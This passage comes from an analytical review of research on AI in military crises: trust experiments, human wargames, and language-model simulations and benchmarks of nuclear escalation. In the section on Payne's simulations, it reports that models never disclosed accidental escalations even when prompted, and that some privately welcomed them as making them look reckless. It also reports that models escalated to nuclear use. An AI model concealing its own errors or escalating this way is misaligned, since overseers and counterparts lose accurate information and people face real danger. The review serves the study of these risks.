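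In this conjoint experiment, a computer randomly combined nine features in each version, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, the number of civilian casualties and the rules that governed it. Because the combinations were random, any average difference in trust between, for example, precise and less precise systems must come from precision, not from another feature that usually goes with it.

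On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It was 0.68 for intelligence collection, significantly higher than for strikes. Officers also trusted AI more when it was not fully autonomous and when international rules governed it. These averages are all slightly above the neutral midpoint of 0.5, but Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, an earlier commentary for the Brookings Institution, says that service members question the merits of teaming with machines in such a war. Officers can trust a precise system somewhat and still doubt the merits of teaming with machines.

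The survey measured attitudes, and nobody in it received advice they could follow or reject. Its results are also only loosely connected to crisis decisions, which Lushenko says he is studying. The scenario describes an army using a technology in a war that has already started, rather than a general reading a computer's assessment of whether a rival is about to attack. The higher trust in AI for intelligence is still relevant, because in the island crisis intelligence would shape what Blue's leaders believe about Red. If officers trust AI more for intelligence because it looks like the least dangerous use, with no one firing a weapon, they may be least sceptical where a mistake could start a war.

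### Escalatory advice

An experiment at CSIS dealt most directly with war and peace. Yasir Atalan, a researcher there, told The Independent in September 2026 that officers who saw escalatory advice made more escalatory choices. His remark is not enough to judge how large the effect was, or whether the same advice from a human would also have had it.

The result is plausible, and it matters partly because the advice officers receive might be slanted. Atalan and colleagues found that language models gave more escalatory advice to some Western governments. If officers move some way towards whatever advice they see, this slant would affect their choices, and American officers would escalate more than they would have without the software.

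It is hard to call this automation bias. In the aircraft task, the picture shows the right answer, but there is no agreed right answer to whether Blue should send a frigate. A researcher can therefore show that advice changed the choice, but not that it made the choice worse.

### Why the results seem to clash

Cadets mostly kept their own answers, Israeli personnel preferred human advice, Australian trainees ignored the machine, and the officers at CSIS apparently followed it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments gave people very different tasks.

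| Task | What people could compare the advice with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an aircraft | A picture they had just seen | Most kept their own answer |
| Approve or reject a strike | Information supplied with the target | Less approval on the software's word, until they saw more detail |
| Shoot or hold fire | Live view of the person | Labels made no measurable difference |
| Choose a response in a crisis | Their own view of the situation | Choices moved towards the advice |

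People seem to rely on advice less when they can see the evidence themselves. This fits the first and third rows, and also the finding that people who did better in practice for the aircraft task switched less. In the survey of 9,000 adults, those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on the algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. In a crisis, nobody has practised guessing a rival's intentions and learned straight away whether they were right, so advice may have more influence.

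It probably also matters whether people answer before or after seeing the advice. In the aircraft task, they had to commit to an answer first, and many people dislike changing their minds. Officers using software like Maven usually see the recommendation first and may never form an independent view. If the same cadets had seen the advice first, they might have shown much more automation bias. Armies could try to limit this bias by requiring analysts to record a judgement before opening the machine's assessment.

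In the Israeli study, aversion was strongest when many civilians might die. If leaders reacted the same way, they would be most reluctant to act on a machine's advice when the action was most destructive, which would be reassuring. But the study, as described, asked about approving strikes, so it does not show whether people would equally distrust a machine that advised them to wait.

Most of these experiments may also understate automation bias, because they gave people good reasons to doubt the advice. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and the Australian instructions warned of errors. Real systems are usually right, because armies would stop using them otherwise. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who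 has seen a hundred correct assessments has less reason to check the next one, and a short experiment cannot easily reproduce that experience.

The experiments also miss one type of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Their design could measure only errors of commission. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike may have made an error of omission. In the island crisis, the equivalent would be failing to respond as Red prepares to sail because a warning system shows nothing.

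### From an aircraft task to a head of government

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary adults on the grounds that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. This is a fair defence, but also a good reason not to apply the experiment's percentages to a president. A head of government usually has hours or days, a room full of advisers and personal responsibility for the result. Leaders also have no picture to check, since the question is usually what a rival intends. Participants in the experiment know their adviser only from a one-line description, whereas leaders know their intelligence chiefs and have views about their reliability.

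A leader may also not know that a machine was involved. Participants in the aircraft task and the Israeli study could prefer a human to an algorithm because the researchers told them which was which. The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship were not told. If a staff officer rewrites a model's conclusion in the standard format, the leader will trust it as they would a human's, even if they are averse to algorithms.

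The experiments are more useful for understanding the people lower down who decide what reaches the leader. A duty officer with a missile warning has minutes, a screen and a few sources to compare, which is fairly similar to having ten seconds and a picture of a wing in an experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three officers in a chain would accept a false warning 10 percent of the time. If each checks it against separate evidence, it will reach the leader once in 1,000 cases. If the second and third simply trust the first, it will reach the leader once in 10. These experiments try to measure the rate for one officer, which is the same in both cases. Testing people one at a time cannot show how much the officers rely on one another.

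## Wargames with human players

In a wargame, officers argue in the same room and then have to deal with the other side's response. A survey can record whether a former official says she would trust an AI system's warning of an invasion, but not whether she would give the same answer after an admiral had contradicted her or the rival had reacted to her first decision.

Strategists use games to study nuclear crises partly because, as the online magazine War on the Rocks notes, they have no nuclear wars between states to observe. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes games that train people from games designed to answer a question. Researchers run some of the second kind once or twice to explore a new problem, and others often enough to compare groups of players.

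### A rival whose software is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two tabletop games from early 2023 that tested whether people handle a crisis differently when they don't know how much a rival relies on AI. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They made decisions for Green State, whose smaller ally, Orange State, was in a dispute over maritime territory with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. The designers invented the countries to keep players' opinions of China or the United States out of the results.

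The organisers assigned players at random to two rooms. Both rooms received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's goals, which were to deter Purple and avoid a wider war, but their intelligence estimates differed. The first room's estimate described Purple's AI, which was roughly equal to Green's. Players in the second room knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions.

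| Round | What Purple did | What each player chose | Difference between the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put pressure on Orange | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military or economic responses | None significant, in type or strength |
| 2 | Fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange | A military response, and which part of Purple's military network to attack | None significant |
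| 3 | Struck bases, satellites and warning radars, including Green's, and threatened nuclear use | The same as in round 2 | More aggressive conventional responses in the second room |

In the last two rounds, players also rated the nuclear risk of their own choice from 1 to 6. The ratings did not differ significantly between the rooms.

The players' discussions help to explain the last row. Players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to notice small signals, and in the first round they chose the mildest responses 10 times, against 4 in the other room. Players who didn't know more often chose medium-strength moves that would test Purple, 23 times against 14. (CSIS's percentages imply about 39 choices per room, or 13 players, so the count may leave out a few of the 29.) After the large attack in round 3, the players who didn't know about the AI argued for "escalating to de-escalate", partly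 to make up for their lack of information.

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. Its games can't support this conclusion, because both groups of players faced a rival with AI. The games show at most the effect of knowing about the rival's AI. Testing the effect of AI itself would require a third group facing a rival without it, which CSIS suggests for future games.

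The sample was also too small to rule out large effects. Suppose 30 percent of such experts would respond forcefully to a rival whose AI they understood, and 70 percent to one whose AI they didn't. With 14 players in one room and 15 in the other, researchers would miss this difference about half the time. The one significant result could be luck. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and if AI knowledge made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test. The result is plausible, since Schelling's model also predicts trouble when each side must guess the other's instructions, but the experiment needs repeating.

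The most useful result of the games may be the players' own concern that disrupting an opponent's decision-support systems could backfire. Players in the first room wanted to confuse or disable the part of Purple's network that supports decisions, which might slow the crisis, but they worried about hitting data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications. Some players in the second room feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice. In the island crisis, Blue might jam Red's sensors to protect its ships and leave Red's president with a forecast based on week-old images.

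Players in both rooms also wanted more surveillance of Purple. They were experienced and recognised that Purple's warning software might mistake the extra aircraft for preparations to attack, but they decided that the information was worth the risk. Their decision was a step in the spiral that Jervis described.

### Slow advice and fast opponents

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) gives reasons to expect that AI will slow leaders' decisions, although many warnings about AI assume it will speed them up. For the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Chivvis and Kavanagh wrote a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan and took a group of technology and regional experts through it. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts had to judge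 the assistant's reliability as well as that of their human advisers. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table.

A rival's AI could also slow officials down. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to work out whether it was genuine while members of Congress demanded a tougher response, and proof that it was fake might come too late to calm the public.

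Chivvis and Kavanagh see drawbacks and benefits in the delay. The United States could lose the initiative and have to react to China's moves. But an assistant that proposed unfamiliar options or attacked the group's favourite plan could break up groupthink, the tendency of a group under pressure to settle on one view. It could also cause groupthink if people believed it was all-knowing. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. A system built by the Defense Department might also recommend different actions from one built elsewhere, and the richest departments can build the best systems.

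The workshop produced a list of possible effects, and Chivvis and Kavanagh report no measurements of how long decisions took. The workshop probably overstates how much leaders would question the advice, because the experts knew it came from an AI and had been invited to think about the AI's effects. The officers who received the false report about the Chinese ship had no such prompt, and they prepared to act on the report. In a real meeting, participants might also defer to a president who liked the AI's plan and keep their doubts to themselves.

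A fast opponent can take away the time that careful leaders want. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. ChatGPT played Russia, and fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played their own countries. The Arctic crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Five turns covered about 24 hours. In the institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an earlier game on Taiwan, human players and a generative AI each played the US National Security Council.

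Some players said that the speed of ChatGPT's replies put them under constant pressure and made them keep reassessing the risk of escalation. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped Arctic oil exports, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. These moves divided the allies, some of whom wanted to keep pressing while others feared losing the public argument.

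Unlike the experts in the Carnegie workshop, the attachés could not question ChatGPT, because it was playing their enemy. They also found its intentions hard to interpret, since it described what its moves achieved but not why it chose them. A real adversary would not explain itself either, but allies would know something about its leader and his past behaviour. Neither exercise measured whether haste led to worse decisions.

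### Trust in an untried system

In the Taiwan wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider runs at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, an AI system linked the defences of an American carrier group, judged which nearby vessels were threats and chose which targets to fire at first. Its main appeal was speed, because the crews in the scenario could not keep up with the number of Chinese aircraft and boats around them. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) reports the results for 48 teams, made up of 214 participants with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds. The games ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the institution's archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024).

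The teams played deputy cabinet officials advising the president. Boats from China's maritime militia, civilian vessels that work with its armed forces, had been manoeuvring dangerously close to American ships and had fired on a helicopter. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid escalation. Teams chose from a list of orders that ranged from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI select targets and shoot. The briefing gave the AI's tested accuracy at judging threats as 70 to 85 percent in some games and 95 to 99 percent in others. The designers also varied whether the crew had basic or thorough training.

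Neither difference had a significant effect on what the teams recommended. This is surprising given how much the two systems differed in accuracy. The script mentions hundreds of incidents over three days. In 300 incidents, the better system would misjudge 3 to 15 and the worse one 45 to 90. The West Point cadets, by contrast, did respond to evidence of testing. Perhaps the teams thought accuracy mattered less because they planned to keep the final decision with a person. Or 48 teams may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

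In the second half of the game, the president has switched the system on, regardless of the team's advice. A destroyer that is part of the system opens fire on the militia boats and causes heavy casualties. Because the accident is scripted, the game can show how officials respond to one, but not whether AI makes such accidents likely. Their responses depended on how China behaved. In one version of the script, China called for calm and withdrew its boats. In the other, it claimed the waters around Taiwan, while intelligence reported a secret speech by Xi Jinping about reunification. The experts changed their plans in response to evidence about the rival's intentions, but the data don't show them doing so in response to evidence about the system's quality.

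*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), an article first published by Vox, describes a later session in Washington in which Keating, a Vox correspondent, was on a team advising Xi. The team considered a similar system that had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. They turned it on but required a human order before it fired. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel, and soon the two countries were close to war. Keating reports that every group in the session kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

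The script made the cautious choice end badly, so the outcome is dramatic but is little evidence about the value of human control. The article does not explain how a system that needed a human order fired without one. The players' reluctance to let the AI fire on its own is better evidence, and it is consistent with the aversion to software in the Israeli targeting experiment.

People do not always distrust a new tool, though. Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, describes an earlier series of games that put players on the brink of nuclear war with no clear way to win or back down. The designers gave them a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command and control, and warned that its effects were uncertain. Players dismissed the uncertainty and hoped the weapon would get them out of the crisis. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were more inclined to use it and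 to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

The difference may be that an automatic gun threatened to take control away from the players, while the cyber weapon seemed to offer a way out of a hopeless position. If so, the most dangerous analysis tool in a crisis would be one whose results matched what frightened leaders hoped was true, for example that Blue could now find nearly all of Red's launchers.

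### The nuclear threshold

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* examines whether military AI makes nuclear use more likely. The think tank and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist held an off-the-record workshop in Washington, where participants ranked responses to an imaginary mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, then conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded using a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area as highly escalatory, and as politically unacceptable over NATO territory.

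The Atlantic Council concludes that AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties matter more. It does think AI worsens existing risks, because added speed and opaque systems leave more room for misperception. Operators may also be unable to tell enemy interference from an ordinary malfunction. In the Hoover script, a Chinese leader who saw an American destroyer open fire would similarly struggle to tell whether the ship had malfunctioned or been ordered to fire.

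The ranking is good evidence that people on NATO's side would be reluctant to answer drones with a nuclear weapon. It is much weaker evidence about Russia, because Russian officials did not rank the options. To show that AI made no difference, the organisers would need a second group to rank responses to the same attack by drones without AI.

Even if the conclusion is right, AI can still change the damage and the targets. James Acton, whose work on entanglement the first section describes, told Keating that if American AI let the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. Chinese leaders would be reacting to approaching defeat and would care little which technology had caused it.

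In the Arctic game, too, the fighting stayed below open war. ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat and justified its military moves in humanitarian or legal terms. The attachés recognised this as Russian behaviour, but outside specialists on Russia found it too calm. They expected more bluff and more sudden, disproportionate steps, as in a repeated game of chicken. Wolfe gives two probable reasons for the restraint. The designers' prompt penalised escalation by averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and domestic instability, and models trained on a broad range of texts tend towards reasoned, consensus-style answers.

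The prompt was meant to adapt, for instance by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's influence if NATO used force, but these changes were too small to alter ChatGPT's behaviour much. ChatGPT raised the pressure step by step, which looked predetermined to some players. A government that rehearsed against such an opponent might come to expect that a real rival would never panic.

### What the designers decided in advance

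These exercises differ a good deal in how much the players could affect and in what the AI actually was.

| | Players | The rival | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 29 experts | Escalated by script | Described in an intelligence estimate |
| Chivvis and Kavanagh | A group of technology and regional experts | Part of a written scenario | A hypothetical assistant |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts in 48 teams | One of two scripted versions of China | A weapon described in a briefing |
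| Atlantic Council | Workshop participants | An imaginary attack | Imaginary drones |
| Wolfe | 15 NATO representatives | ChatGPT, following a prompt | ChatGPT itself |

Scripts keep groups comparable. If Purple had reacted freely in each CSIS room, the rooms would soon have faced different crises, and researchers could not have told whether the AI estimate or the course of events had caused a difference. But a script also removes a game's main advantage over a survey, which is an opponent that responds to the players. Purple escalated whether the players threatened it or tried to calm it, so researchers could not learn whether restraint would have ended the crisis. A spiral could not develop either, because it requires two sides that respond to each other. In this respect, the CSIS and Hoover games are closer to experiments with a dramatized questionnaire and a group discussion. Only the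 Arctic game had an opponent that composed its own replies.

The imagined capabilities are a more serious limitation for judging analysis tools. None of the five games gave human players a working decision-support system. Players responded only to descriptions of one. People ask sensible questions about an AI assistant they have read about, but actual advice may influence them more, as the later CSIS experiment on officers suggests. The games are therefore better evidence of what experts believe about AI than of how they would use it under pressure.

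The players are also a narrow group. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective, and CSIS wants more players from other countries. Chinese or Russian officials might respond differently to an unexplained algorithm, and the risk of war by misjudgement depends on how both sides respond.

Wargame studies usually run few games. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* says that most games described as analytic do not adequately measure statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or include enough control games, mainly for lack of resources. A direct test of whether analysis software prevents wars would let two human sides react freely to each other and give both sides working software in a randomly chosen half of the games. If a fifth of the games without software ended in war and the software cut this to a tenth, researchers would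 need about 400 games, with 800 teams in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of the Hoover games, that would take more than 15 years.

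## Language models in simulated crises

War on the Rocks points out that language models can play hundreds of crisis games in hours, while human players manage dozens in months. This gets around the shortage of games that limits human wargaming, and it lets researchers change one detail of a crisis and run it again. Panda and Reddie object that such games produce data about language models and little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Their objection matters less for judging analysis tools, because staffs already use language models and need to know the models' tendencies. The bigger problem is that researchers have mostly asked models to act as heads of state, while armed forces use them to summarise reports, forecast events and draft options.

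### The 2024 studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each control an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote out its private reasoning, chose up to three actions from a list of 27 that ran from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and could also send messages. At the end of each day, a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, ten times each, from three starting points: one neutral, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

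*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and added up the points. No model's score fell significantly over the 14 days from any starting point, and every model built up its armed forces although it could have chosen to disarm. Four of the models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 percent of these models' actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. The share was 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without this training. Its explanation for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it."

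The escalation score can mislead because it rises with the number of actions a model takes. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base, about 21 against 19, although GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear strikes. The shares of violent and nuclear actions are a better guide. By those measures, GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, was clearly the most dangerous model, and Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) concludes that safety training matters. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still launched a few nuclear strikes despite their safety training.

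Lamparth and colleagues had language models play the same Taiwan game as 214 human experts. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible orders and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggression depended on which model was used and on whether the researchers asked for a team's orders directly or had the model first write out a discussion among the players. Those discussions lacked real exchanges between players. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome, which suggests that models may not be useful for rehearsing against a particular foreign leader.

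### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed simulation so far is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

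Each turn began with a reflection, in which the model assessed the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own forecasting skill. It then forecast the opponent's next action, with a confidence level. Next it issued a signal, a public statement of its intended action, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The two sides chose at the same time. In later turns, each could see how far the opponent's recent actions had matched its signals.

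The models chose from 30 options adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne numbered the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but showed the models only the descriptions. To simulate accidents, he programmed a 5 to 15 percent chance that any nuclear option a model chose, even a threat, would be replaced with an option up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

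In all 21 games at least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons, and in 95 percent both did. Panda and Reddie's summary instead gives 95 percent as the share in which at least one side did. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The tactical-use figure counts every game in which a side reached the step for tactical use or any higher step. Two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities, which involve no explosion, and Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear use on three occasions. The share of games with actual nuclear use may therefore be somewhat lower than 95 percent.

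| Highest step reached, as a share of each model's 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row covers three games, and a model deliberately chose all-out attack in only one of them. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a game in which the briefing said the enemy was about to strike. In the other two games, the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's choice to all-out attack. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below, in one game and several tactical strikes, three steps below, in the other. Three steps was the furthest an accident could move a choice. But a few of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out attack, which may have misled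 some readers.

These games are too few to show what a model would never do. If Claude tended to choose all-out attack in one game out of six, it would still get through 14 games without doing so about 8 percent of the time. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all of the findings with statistical confidence.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side that held more territory would win. In 11 of these twelve games, one side won outright by gaining a decisive lead, and six ended well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models and reached the step for tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached that step in all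 eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

Payne's explanation is that a deadline makes defeat final. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind, had no future turn to recover, and would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponents had seen many turns of restraint and did not predict the strike. In another game, Gemini predicted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose the tactical nuclear strikes that an accident then turned into all-out war.

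The deadlines set a date after which a loss could not be reversed, but they did not reduce the time for thinking, since a model can write as much on turn 12 as on turn 1. They resemble the fear of a future shift in power in Fearon's account of war more than the pressure on a leader who has ten minutes to respond to a warning. The results are therefore weak evidence about decision time, but better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on how someone describes the situation. A test that finds a model cautious in one setting can't guarantee caution in another.

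Even that finding is less certain than it looks, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the briefing warned that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Another said that defeat meant the end of the regime and that all options had to be considered. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but points out that each model behaved in a recognisable way across stories. Running each story with and without its deadline would separate the two effects and would take a few dozen more games.

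### Nobody admitted an accident

There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. Each time, the model that had the accident received a prompt explaining what had happened and suggesting that it consider telling the opponent, but no model ever did. Some models wrote in their private reasoning that the accident was useful because it made them look reckless.

The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 attributed the escalation to Claude's habit of escalating and its unreliable signals. By a rough calculation from Payne's counts, accidents made up around 15 percent of nuclear-level moves, so a careful observer would have considered an accident possible each time. A staff that used a model to interpret a single surprising launch would want it to consider that possibility too. Real governments have sometimes explained themselves better, as when American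 and Russian officers shared a warning room in 1999. But Payne's players had only public statements and conditional threats, with no hotline or third party, and an admission that a move was accidental might have been hard to believe.

### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's scoring rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to how much more severe it was, and a lead of five points ended the game. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but the rules deducted no points for civilian deaths. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A player with a weaker army and more warheads had little chance of winning without using nuclear weapons.

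The same rules may explain what Payne calls a "somewhat alarming" result. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of their moves. In this game a concession could only lose ground, because any territory one side gained was lost by the other, whereas in 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions over Cuba and were both better off.

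The rules cannot be the whole explanation, since the models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards mild and diplomatic answers, and that a bad enough position can override this restraint. He cannot check this because OpenAI has not published its training details.

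Panda and Reddie think the main cause is the models' training data. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use or how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text learns the exaggeration but not the doubts. Rivera and colleagues made a similar guess in 2024, noting that scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, but they left it to others to test.

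Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, offer a third explanation in War on the Rocks. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation that other studies have attributed to the models.

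Their evidence is thin, as they admit, because they ran only three versions a few times each. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and a menu of 30 options, about half of them violent or nuclear, might itself suggest violence. If they are right, though, the finding matters for armed forces, because commanders nearly always give their staff an objective. Even if a model looks restrained when it has no goal, a commander still knows little about how it will behave when asked how to hold an island.

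League and Dawson want an experiment on a single model and a single crisis that separately varies whether the players set their own goals or receive them and whether they write their own moves or pick from a list. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. It would show whether either factor matters, but the effect of the training text would be harder to isolate because researchers can't easily retrain a leading model on different text.

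Without human players in the same game, a simulation also cannot show whether models escalate more than people do. Payne compares his results with the absence of nuclear use in war since 1945, but real leaders are not scored on territory. Officers playing his game with the same deadlines and scoring might also have used nuclear weapons often. Of the simulations described here, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues included people, and it offered no nuclear options.

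### Asking for one answer at a time

Researchers can avoid some problems of game design by describing a crisis and asking a model to recommend one response. CSIS did this in its foreign policy benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises one round, in which seven models answered questions about 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models differed a great deal, and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 recommended far more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models again gave their most aggressive advice to the United States and Britain.

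Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI then built a similar test for nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios, each written by a specialist and reviewed by others. About half are crises, and the rest concern arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and ways to prevent it. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. They asked eight models every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

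In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together made up 8 percent of answers from Baidu's ERNIE, the lowest share, and 23 percent from the Chinese model GLM, the highest. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use, and each of the other models did so in less than 2 percent of its answers.

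These figures look much lower than Payne's partly because they are percentages of answers, while his are percentages of games. Payne's games lasted about 15 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If a model picked nuclear use in 2 percent of its choices, independently each time, about 45 percent of such games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring, the pressure that built up over turns, and his broader definition of tactical use.

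| | Task for the model | Nuclear use | Human players for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Run one of eight countries for 14 days | About 0.2% of actions at most, or 7% without safety training | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Give a team's orders in a Taiwan crisis | Not an option | 214 experts |
| Payne | Lead one of two states for up to 40 turns | Up to 95% of games | None |
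| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers | None |

The two CSIS benchmarks seem to contradict each other about the United States. In the first, the models gave American decision-makers some of the most escalatory advice, but in the nuclear benchmark they recommended nuclear options least often for the United States, in about 10 percent of answers, compared with 31 percent for North Korea and 20 percent for Pakistan. Both results could be true if the models recommend conventional force to strong states and nuclear threats to weaker nuclear states. This would roughly match those states' published strategies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling the differences a bias. Still, an American analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do next may get an answer based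 on what North Korea says in public.

Added pressure had less effect than the choice of country. Saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models did not change significantly. Payne found GPT-5.2 very sensitive to deadlines, but a few alarming sentences in a single question changed its answers only slightly. This suggests that Payne's result depended more on a losing position and a final turn than on dramatic wording.

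### The same question, five times

The most important finding for analysts is that models often answered the same question differently from run to run. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, about the rate expected if a model gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time on every question. On 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so on 42 percent.

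The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the variation might come from a preference for certain positions on the list, but they found that this preference was small. Most of the variation comes from how language models choose words. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and this test used a fairly high value.

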